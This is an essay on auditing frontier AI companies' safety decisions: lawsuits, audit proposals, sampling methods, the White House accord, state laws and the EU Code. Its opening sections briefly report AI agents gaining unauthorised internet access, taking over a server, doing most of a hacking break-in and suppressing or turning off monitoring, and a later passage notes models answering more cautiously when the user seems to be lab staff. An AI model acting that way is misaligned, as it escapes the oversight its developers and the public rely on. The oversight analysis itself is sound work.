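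In the lawsuit he filed on 16 November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta later wrote that the company had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*).

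OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened. The comparison with other labs is relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care by industry standards, but it doesn't answer the charge that the company ignored warnings from its own systems and staff.

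That charge depends on what people knew, which METR's seven questions did not cover. OpenAI as a company had plenty of warning by 7 July, including unauthorised internet access in May, the message board in June and a server takeover in July. No individual is publicly known to have had all that information. The state's case would be much stronger if someone did have it all, or if managers had made sure they wouldn't hear about it.

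Lawyers for the state could ask for emails, incident records and board papers, and question witnesses under oath about matters such as:

- what the team that saw the message board in May reported, and to whom
- what the responders on 27 June knew about the agents' earlier internet access
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether anyone recommended waiting
- what the SSC received before 21 July, and what it asked OpenAI to do

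The third answer would show whether the restart was an override. There is reason to expect something from the fourth, because Kolter disclosed delays under oath in the Musk trial that he had declined to discuss with a reporter.

None of this is certain to become public. The two sides could settle before any witness testifies, and a judge could keep commercially sensitive documents sealed. OpenAI could also claim legal privilege over some of what its outside lawyers and their experts wrote. The state's lawyers will look for evidence that helps them win, so they have little reason to present cases in which responders stopped a run in time.

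The lawsuit may also make companies less willing to publish the safety problems they find. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A competitor that found a similar problem might keep it private. But Bonta also blames OpenAI's lack of transparency for the public not knowing the full extent of the risk, so silence would not necessarily protect that competitor.

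## What would an audit of safety decisions examine?

An auditor would compare what a company's advisers recommended with what its executives and board did, and judge both against criteria set in advance. Much of the evidence would be routine records such as memos, minutes and approval emails. The hard parts are finding decisions that nobody logged, and choosing whether to judge only how the company reached a decision or also whether it accepted too much risk.

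### The frontier AI auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed what they call frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its models and conduct meet the applicable standards. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits and so have a stake in the proposal. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that his think tank, AVERI, is planning some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

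The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Governance includes who decides to develop or release a model, how the company responds to incidents, and whether its staff habitually cut corners.

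Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company because it may run dozens of models at once. An auditor who checked only the main product could correctly find it well controlled and miss a riskier model that only staff use. In the Hugging Face break-in, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking.

The plan sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they can support. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment starts soon.

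| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could learn about safety decisions | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Glaring gaps between the company's policy and its paperwork for that system | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
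| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' inner workings; internal safety arguments; decision records; staff from several departments | Whether people followed the release process in the cases examined | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; any process or decision; relevant internal messages | Major decisions and safety exceptions, as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
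| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Whether the company is deliberately deceiving its auditors | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice of the time as AAL-1 and count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report among the first audits at that level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR has since done broader work at four companies, but its published accounts don't mention reading the records of executives' release decisions.

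For overrides, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements, so if managers said the advisers had supported a launch, the auditor would probably believe them. An AAL-2 auditor reads decision records and escalation logs and asks staff how decisions are made in practice, but still assumes that the company is not actively lying. The authors note that financial auditors, who have far more experience, have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud.

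### A narrower kind of review

Eight months earlier, in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) had proposed a narrower review that checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. Brundage and colleagues also want to apply outside standards. Five people, including Homewood and Brundage, worked on both papers, so the two proposals aren't independent.

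Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four groups:

- structural, such as organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with senior executives
- procedural, such as internal reports and approval emails
- operational, such as interviews with ordinary staff and message threads
- technical, such as test results and system logs

Their "minimalist" review uses only the structural group. The reviewer would see what the board decided but might not see what the safety advisers recommended, and so could easily miss an override by the chief executive. Their "more ambitious" version adds procedural documents and staff interviews, which should be enough to find such an override.

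### Fixing the criteria

Suppose an auditor examines the imagined launch of 1 March. The product team had switched the model on for a few customers in February, and the chief executive then ordered the launch against the advisory group's advice.

The auditor starts with the version of the company's framework that applied on the day, and turns each promise into checks with a yes or no answer, one of the methods that Homewood and colleagues describe. If the framework promises that the advisory group will review every launch, the auditor might check that:

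- the group issued a written recommendation
- the group issued it before any customer had access
- it covered the version that the company launched
- the chief executive recorded a decision afterwards

Many safety promises are too vague to audit. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words like "severe" and "acceptable". Homewood and colleagues single out a clause in which Anthropic said it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. An auditor could not find Anthropic in breach of this clause, because "may" does not require the company to seek input.

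It helps if the auditor and the company agree on the meaning of unclear passages before the auditor opens any files. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex because they read the same passage differently, and by then each side had something to gain from its own reading. If a passage is too unclear to interpret, the auditor can report that nobody could determine whether the company complied.

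### Comparing the advice with the decision

Next, the auditor collects the test results and the advisory group's recommendation. The group's original email is better evidence than a summary written for the audit. The auditor also confirms that the tests covered the product customers received, because engineers can weaken a filter without changing the model.

The auditor then reads the chief executive's decision and the board minutes. Comparing the recommendation with the executive decision reveals the override, because the recommendation was to wait six weeks and the decision was to launch on 1 March. The minutes show whether the directors knew of the advice when they let the launch stand. The dates show the February bypass, since customers had the model before the group had recommended anything.

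Companies reasonably worry about letting outsiders read such files. Homewood and colleagues describe how an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data in the cloud. They suggest secure reading rooms and a record of every file a reviewer opens. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors could work on monitored company devices, and that only some members of the team need to see the most sensitive material.

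Board minutes and approval emails can reveal an override, and Homewood and colleagues rate them as moderately confidential. They rate test results and monitoring systems as highly confidential. An auditor could therefore establish that the chief executive rejected the advice, and would not need to learn how to trick the filter.

Legally privileged documents are harder to audit, because a company that shows a lawyer's memo to an outside auditor may lose the privilege, and people suing the company could then demand the memo. Homewood and colleagues mention that a law firm could do the review, which may keep its findings privileged. Companies might be more open with such a reviewer, but they would also have a new reason to withhold the findings from everyone else.

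It would be simpler for the company to leave the lawyer's advice out of the audit and hand over the facts, which privilege doesn't cover: what the group recommended, what the chief executive decided, and when. The company would also list the documents it withheld. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. An auditor shouldn't do that when a claim of privilege is sound, but should still tell readers that a relevant memo was withheld.

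### Interviewing the people who disagreed

An auditor who read only documents would miss an override that the chief executive and the group's chair settled by phone before the meeting. Only the people involved could say that the group had first wanted to wait.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors "need access to people, primarily" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). He says giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. That claim is too strong for a recorded override, which an auditor can establish from two documents, but it seems right about softened advice.

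Staff may not speak openly, though. The reasons Homewood and colleagues list are fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and the money employees stand to make if the company does well. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the aviation regulator's interests when certifying aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised a safety concern.

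The auditor, rather than the company, should therefore choose whom to interview. It would be sensible to interview every member of the advisory group in private and ask them all the same questions, so that a meeting with the auditor doesn't mark anyone as a dissenter. One useful question is "The day before the group met, what did you think the company should do?" If four of seven members wanted a delay and the group then recommended a launch, the auditor should find out what happened in between, though the members may simply have heard a good argument.

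### Checking that the safeguards existed

The chief executive's case for launching relied on closer monitoring, so the auditor has to find out whether it was in place. The auditor can check system logs to see whether the monitors were running on 1 March and which customers they covered. The auditor can also send forbidden requests and see whether staff respond to the alerts.

Auditors should run these tests from an account that looks ordinary. Transluce reported in August 2026 that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, though Krywko notes that the effects were small on average.

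The shortage of experts matters most at this stage. Someone who is good at reading minutes may be unable to tell whether a filter for biological questions works. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make audits very hard to staff. Brundage and colleagues would instead have a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing one of the big accounting firms, which know how to review compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, with an evaluation organisation that has the opposite strengths. The specialists could then concentrate on the safeguards while the accountants compare recommendations with decisions, which takes care and persistence more than knowledge of machine learning.

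The company may replace both the filter and the model before the auditor finishes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse or lose force when a system changes materially. A finding about a past decision stays accurate longer, because later changes can't alter what the company's advisers recommended, but it comes too late to affect the launch. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as releases and serious incidents.

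A newer proposal, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), would keep evaluators inside the company continuously, with access similar to an employee's and detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would help with speed, and GovAI argues that it also allows stronger security. But the three areas it recommends covering first are the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions, and whether models are aligned, which leaves out how the chief executive handles advice. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the auditors would come to see things as the company does.

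### Writing the opinion

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The company may correct factual mistakes in a draft, but the auditor should keep a record of the company's responses so that nobody can later present a change of judgement as a factual correction.

For the imagined launch, the auditor's opinion could be short. It would state that the advisory group recommended a six-week delay and that the chief executive launched without one, as the framework allows. It would also state that some customers had the model before the group's review, in breach of the framework, and that the auditor had not seen one legal memo.

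### How many decisions should the auditor read?

Suppose a company made 20 release decisions and departed from safety advice in 2 of them. An auditor picks 5 of the 20 at random. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 decisions from 20, and 8,568 of them include neither departure. The chance of seeing at least one departure is therefore

1 − 8,568/15,504 ≈ 45%.

More often than not, this auditor would find neither departure and could truthfully report that every decision in the sample followed the advice. The chance of finding both is about 5%. The auditor would need to read 14 of the 20 decisions to have a 90% or better chance of finding at least one departure.

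Financial auditors rely on samples because a large company has too many transactions to check individually, but a frontier AI company makes few enough major release decisions that an auditor can read the file on every one. If time is short, starting with the launches that had the worst test results or the tightest schedules makes more sense than picking at random.

Reading all 20 files reveals both departures, but only if the company's log lists all 20 decisions. If somebody left out the two that went against advice, the auditor would read the other 18, find no departures and believe the review was complete. Reading those 18 files more carefully would not help. The auditor has to start from evidence outside the log and check that each item leads back to an entry:

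- **Public traces.** Announcements, system cards and lists of available models give the dates on which customers gained access.
- **Engineering records.** Deployment systems register when a model went live, including models that only staff could use.
- **Computing records.** Heavy use that no known model accounts for may point to one that the company never mentioned.
- **The advisers' own records.** Calendars and sent emails reveal which launches the group discussed, and each member can separately list the ones they opposed.

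If deployment records contain 20 launches and the log contains 18, the auditor can ask about the two that are missing. Gaps are easier to spot if the company numbers each recommendation when the group issues it. An entry can also be wrong, for instance if it records "no objection" when the group had objected. The auditor can check for this by comparing entries with the copies that recipients kept.

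These checks work best for public launches, which are hard to hide. When a chief executive cancels a launch that the advisers had cleared, no model goes live, so the advisers' calendars and emails may be the only trace. Internal use is even harder to check. Brundage and colleagues regard confirming that a company has disclosed everything as one of the main obstacles to their two highest assurance levels, and suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal what a company has hidden. A small group could still keep an override out of every record, but interviewing more people would increase the number who would have to lie to hide it.

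### Following the rules and accepting too much risk

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework and the way a company applies it are good enough to control the risk. An auditor reviewing a single launch can likewise give a procedural opinion on whether the company followed its rules and a substantive opinion on whether it accepted too much risk.

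Suppose the imagined company had never run the February trial. Its framework requires safety tests, a written recommendation, a written decision by the chief executive and a briefing for the board committee. All four happened in the right order, and the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, so the company would pass an audit of whether it followed procedure.

But suppose the test reports also show that a novice could trick the filter and obtain dangerous biological instructions in 20 minutes, while staff would take up to 24 hours to review a flagged conversation. Even if the company closed the novice's account the next day, the novice would already have the instructions. The chief executive's only reason for not waiting was that monitoring would make up for the weak filter. Since it couldn't, the company fails on substance. If the company published only the procedural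 opinion, readers could easily mistake a clean result for a judgement that the launch was safe.

A decision can also violate procedure even when the risk is acceptable, as when a product team gives a few customers a harmless model before the required review.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to go beyond a company's own promises, partly because a company can promise very little, but it is hard to find another standard. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that to the imagined launch, an auditor would have to estimate the value of having the model six weeks sooner and the chance that somebody would use it to make a weapon. Two competent auditors could reach opposite answers. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state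 the probability and severity of harm they will tolerate. That would give the auditor a limit to apply, but somebody would still have to estimate the probability.

An auditor could more easily check whether the chief executive's reasons fitted the evidence available on 1 March and answered the advisers' objection. The auditor doesn't need to know the odds of an attack to see that a review taking up to a day can't reliably stop something that takes 20 minutes. The executives and the board, who have to answer for the result, would still settle honest disagreements about how much risk is worth taking. This check works only if executives write down their answer to the advisers when they make the decision, which OpenAI's published rules don't require.

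## What audits have companies promised or been ordered to undergo?

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Neither arrangement expressly covers whether a chief executive was right to reject safety advice. The Illinois audits could catch some bypassed reviews, because the auditor has to check whether a company followed its own safety framework. The promise to the White House is much vaguer about what the auditor will do.

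### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and representatives of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

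The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It calls on each company to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any problems
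- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives reports from the teams and the auditors

The outside auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company decides what is intended, so a control can pass the audit and still fail to prevent harm. If a company intended its staff to review flagged conversations within 24 hours, and they did, the auditor could report that monitoring worked as intended, even if a novice had gotten dangerous instructions out of the model in 20 minutes.

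None of the four layers deals specifically with the decision to release a model, so the auditor would have no clear duty to compare the advisory group's recommendation with what the chief executive did. A New York Times report on warnings inside OpenAI, published on the day of the signing, illustrates the problem. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the newspaper saw emails in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The emails, as Duball describes them, don't establish that any executive rejected a recommendation to stop. But an auditor working under the accord could report the missing checks without asking who had wanted faster testing.

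The board committee is the more promising part. It hears directly from the auditors and the teams running the controls, so the chief executive is not its only source. It also has to make sure the company fixes any problems. In the imagined release, the directors would probably learn that the filter was weak and would have to make sure engineers fixed it, though the company could launch before the fix was done.

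The committee's independence will depend on the company. OpenAI can presumably meet this commitment with its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors but is not a board committee, so it would not meet the commitment by itself. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who repeatedly stopped launches could lose their seats.

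The clause on auditors uses "independent" twice without defining it. It doesn't rule out a firm that earns most of its income from the company, or one that helped design the controls. Under the accord, the auditors send their reports to the board committee, and there is no commitment to publish them.

Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility of making them law. A company that breaks its promise could still get into legal trouble if it has told customers or investors otherwise. California already accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, and a false statement about an audit could support a similar accusation.

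### The deadlines announced in December

The September document contained no dates. On 3 December the White House's AI task force met the signatories and announced some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What each company should have done | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | End of December 2026 |
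| Engaged an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announced its plan and schedule for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopted minimum standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Convened the independent board committee to check compliance (an aim only) | End of January 2027 |

A company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. This could be harmless, since auditors need time to get started. But a company unsure what standards to set might ask its new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would later be checking its own work.

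The board committees may also have little to discuss in January, because the standards are due by the same date as the meeting and the companies have promised only to "aim" for that date. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31, spend months negotiating access, and still have no report the following December without breaking its promise.

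The White House also described the auditor's job differently this time. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model means watching what it does day to day, so a firm that did this would be operating one of the controls that the September accord wanted an outsider to check.

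The White House did not name any auditors when it announced the dates. METR and Apollo Research already work with several signatories, and the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so some companies might meet the commitment with an existing engagement. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. This makes the deadlines realistic, but meeting them may change very little.

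### Is a voluntary audit worth having?

The accord's supporters mostly defend it as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says other questions remain unanswered.

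METR's reviewers found a missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey by reading documents and asking questions, without needing to understand every part of the model. Trump was therefore too pessimistic when he argued that it is very hard for anyone to examine such complex models. His argument is also a strange defence of an agreement that asks companies to bring in outside examiners.

Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race could reduce the risks. That seems too strong, because a voluntary audit can still help if it finds a broken monitor. But a voluntary system is weakest when an audit would be most useful, because a company that expects a bad result has every reason to choose a narrow scope, and the accord allows this.

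Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a related case for rules, arguing that a credible market protects the public and keeps competitors from undercutting careful auditors. Both writers have a commercial interest, since stricter rules about who may audit AI companies would probably bring more work to established firms.

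Their worry is still sensible. Suppose a company receives two bids. One firm would spend a few weeks examining a single system for $400,000, and another would also read decision records and interview staff for $1.2 million. These prices are consistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their two lowest assurance levels. Either bid could satisfy the accord, and the public might never see either report. The more expensive firm is also more likely to find an override that the company would rather keep private. A conscientious board might hire that firm anyway, but the accord gives it no particular reason to do so.

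Auditors' concern for their reputations may not solve this problem, though some people expect it to. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. An auditor with that history in mind has a strong reason to be careful, but Andersen's reputation suffered because Enron's bankruptcy made it public that the accounts had been wrong. If an auditor approves a weak monitoring system in a confidential report and nobody attacks the system, the approval might never embarrass anyone.

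### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the firmest American measure. From 1 January 2028, it requires audits of the same large developers that California's reporting rules cover. Those developers can't choose to skip an audit in a given year, as signatories of the accord can. California lawmakers considered a similar requirement for SB 53 but removed it before passing the law in 2025.

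The audit covers whether the developer followed its own framework, so it examines some of the company's conduct as well as its models. An auditor who compared the deployment records with the date of the recommendation would find the hypothetical February bypass. The chief executive's override would not count as a deviation, because the framework permits it.

The auditor's access will therefore matter as much as the audit's written scope. According to the Transparency Coalition, the act includes requirements on access and record-keeping. An auditor checking for bypasses would need original, dated records. If the company supplied only a list of completed reviews, the auditor could confirm that those reviews took place but couldn't detect one that the product team had skipped.

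The developer may redact the published audit report on much the same grounds as its other safety documents. The imagined company could probably remove the names of its February customers, but it would struggle to justify hiding that they had the model too early. Readers would then have an outsider's statement that a company broke its own rules, which they rarely get now.

As with SB 53, the main weakness is that a company can protect itself by promising less. A developer whose framework requires an independent group to review every model can fail its audit by missing a single review. A developer whose framework calls for "appropriate review" could skip an independent review and argue that a short conversation was appropriate.

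Public scrutiny provides some protection. If a company deleted a requirement from its framework shortly before its first audit, readers could compare the two versions and ask why. But if the company had never included the requirement, readers would have no change to question, so Illinois may eventually need minimum rules for safety decisions. For example, it could require a written recommendation and a written response to it for every major release.

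Another drawback is the delay in publishing. If the imagined launch took place in March 2028, a yearly audit might not reach the public until 2029. By then the company might have replaced the model several times. A late report could still influence how executives behave, since they would know in advance that someone would read the records.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

Illinois requires large developers to obtain audits, and California has started to regulate the auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026. The group has an interest in presenting these laws as a success, since its staff testified at hearings on the California bills and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

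SB 813 calls for California's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which are third-party AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry and allows only the people and firms on it to sell or carry out AI audits. As the Transparency Coalition describes them, neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

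The registry could partly answer Desai's question about who audits the auditors, since customers and regulators would at least know which firms do audits. But registration alone doesn't show that a firm can test a filter for biological questions or would stand up to a client. That depends on the standards, which the working groups haven't written yet.

The definition of "audit" may also matter a lot. METR, which is based in Berkeley, reviews companies' risk reports for free. If California treated those reviews as audits, METR might have to register, and expensive registration requirements could discourage small nonprofits. If California defined audits narrowly, a company might avoid registered auditors by calling the same work an evaluation. The company could still keep its promise to the White House, because the accord accepts an evaluator.

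Standard-setters can build on existing frameworks. The Transparency Coalition describes the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023, as the only generally recognised one. It is voluntary, and state lawmakers are using it as a baseline. Deutscher mentions a newer framework for AI safety audits from the start-up AIUC, which consulted several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large firms. Companies' advice is valuable because they know how their systems work, but they would also benefit from a standard they already meet.

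Virginia is at an earlier stage and has not yet ordered an audit. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. If that goes to plan, legislators should have a licensing bill to consider in early 2027. Licensing could offer more protection than a register if applicants had to prove their competence first and the state could revoke licences.

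These laws address a shortage of competent auditors. The Carnegie guide to SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Ordering more audits before there are enough competent auditors could produce many confident reports by firms that don't understand what they are auditing.

### External evaluation under the European Code

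OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other signatories of the Code of Practice have already committed to outside evaluation. Before a model with systemic risk goes on the European market, independent evaluators are supposed to test it for that risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security. The company has to give them adequate access, information and time.

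There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the necessary assessment. It also doesn't need them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

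The second exception is reasonable because the field has so few experts, and a company shouldn't have to abandon a safe model because every evaluator is busy. But it could also reward a half-hearted search. If a company offers evaluators three days and a low fee and nobody accepts, the AI Office should ask whether anyone would have accepted better terms before it agrees that no evaluator was available.

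These evaluations concern models and their safeguards. A separate provision of the Code comes closer to examining decisions. It calls for companies to make someone responsible for assurance about how well they assess and reduce risk. That person reports to the board or another suitable independent body. The assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external. An outside firm hired for this could read the advisory group's recommendation and the chief executive's answer, but a signatory could also decide that internal assurance was enough.

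Under the Code, signatories are also supposed to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its launch, and not to retaliate against those who test it and publish their findings responsibly. This helps the public learn about the model, but it doesn't give researchers a right to see who approved the launch.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require independent audits of the largest AI companies' models. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported that requirement at a roundtable with lawmakers in September 2026. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

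OpenAI backed only parts of the bill, but its support is still notable because praising voluntary audits would have been easier. A federal mandate would also benefit OpenAI, which already pays some outside assessors and hosts evaluators, because competitors would have to bear similar costs. Its support could still be sincere, but this is a reason to watch which definition of an audit the company favours.

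CBS News describes the proposal as an independent audit of companies' models, while *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes it as a requirement to embed outside evaluators in the development process. Embedded evaluators could reveal much more about decisions, since an evaluator present in February might see the product team switch the model on before the review. This would help only if evaluators were allowed to report what people did as well as what the model did.

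The bill was before the House in September, and its prospects looked poor. Duball reported at the end of that month that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive".

### The proposals by Hassabis and Amodei

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects the brokers and can fine or expel them. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites.

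A shared body could pay specialists well, apply the same tests to every company and keep working relationships from depending on one client. It would also make it harder for a company to hire whichever laboratory seemed most lenient.

But FINRA gets much of its power from the law. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI company could ignore or leave a purely voluntary body after an unwelcome result. To detect overrides, such a body would also have to do more than test models. FINRA's inspectors read brokers' records and question their staff, so FINRA is a better guide to auditing decisions than the plan to test models before deployment.

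In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", as Rubio-Licht reports. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed that federal legislation provide for evaluators inside the labs.

Checking whether a company keeps its commitments requires more than testing its models. If Anthropic's policy requires staff to send internal criticism to the board, an embedded evaluator could check whether the board received it. The evaluator might also hear about an objection before a launch, in time for someone to act on it. As with the Illinois audit, however, the chief executive could reject the objection without breaking a commitment.

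Evaluators who work beside employees every day may become reluctant to criticise them, as Lilian Edwards warned about embedded assessment in general. Rotating the teams would reduce this risk, though new evaluators would need time to learn how the company works. Letting evaluators send serious concerns directly to the board's safety committee would also help, because they wouldn't first have to persuade a manager they sit next to.

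Musk has called for competitors, including three or four leading Chinese companies, to test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skills and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them or to learn how another company's model works. A company would also be very unlikely to give a rival its board minutes.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", an objection that applies to all these plans. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix what evaluators find. The accord asks board committees to make sure companies fix their problems, but nobody outside a company can force it to do so.

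### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who selects the auditor? | Does it examine decisions as well as models? | What does the public receive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The company | Not expressly; the auditor checks whether controls work as intended | No promised audit report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | The company arranges an independent audit | Yes, where the company's framework or the act sets a rule | The audit report, with redactions |
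| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding rules for auditors, but no duty to have an audit | The customer, from registered auditors | Depends on the standards | The registry creates no new duty to publish audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of licensing | No audit yet | No audit yet | Any public recommendations from the study |
| FRONTIER Act | Would be binding if passed | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
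| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding | The company, from qualified evaluators | Mainly models; external assurance about processes is optional | Summaries, where necessary |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not settled | The body would probably assign its own testers | The discussions concern testing models | Not settled |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | A proposal, now including legislation | Not settled | Yes, as far as the company has made commitments | Not settled |

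### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Under the accord, the European Code and SB 315, the developer chooses or arranges its own outside scrutiny. There are practical reasons for this. A company knows which systems need specialist skills, has to let the auditor into its offices and may reasonably refuse a firm that also works for a competitor. Companies in most other industries also choose their own auditors.

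But letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can badly distort what the auditors report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

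The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

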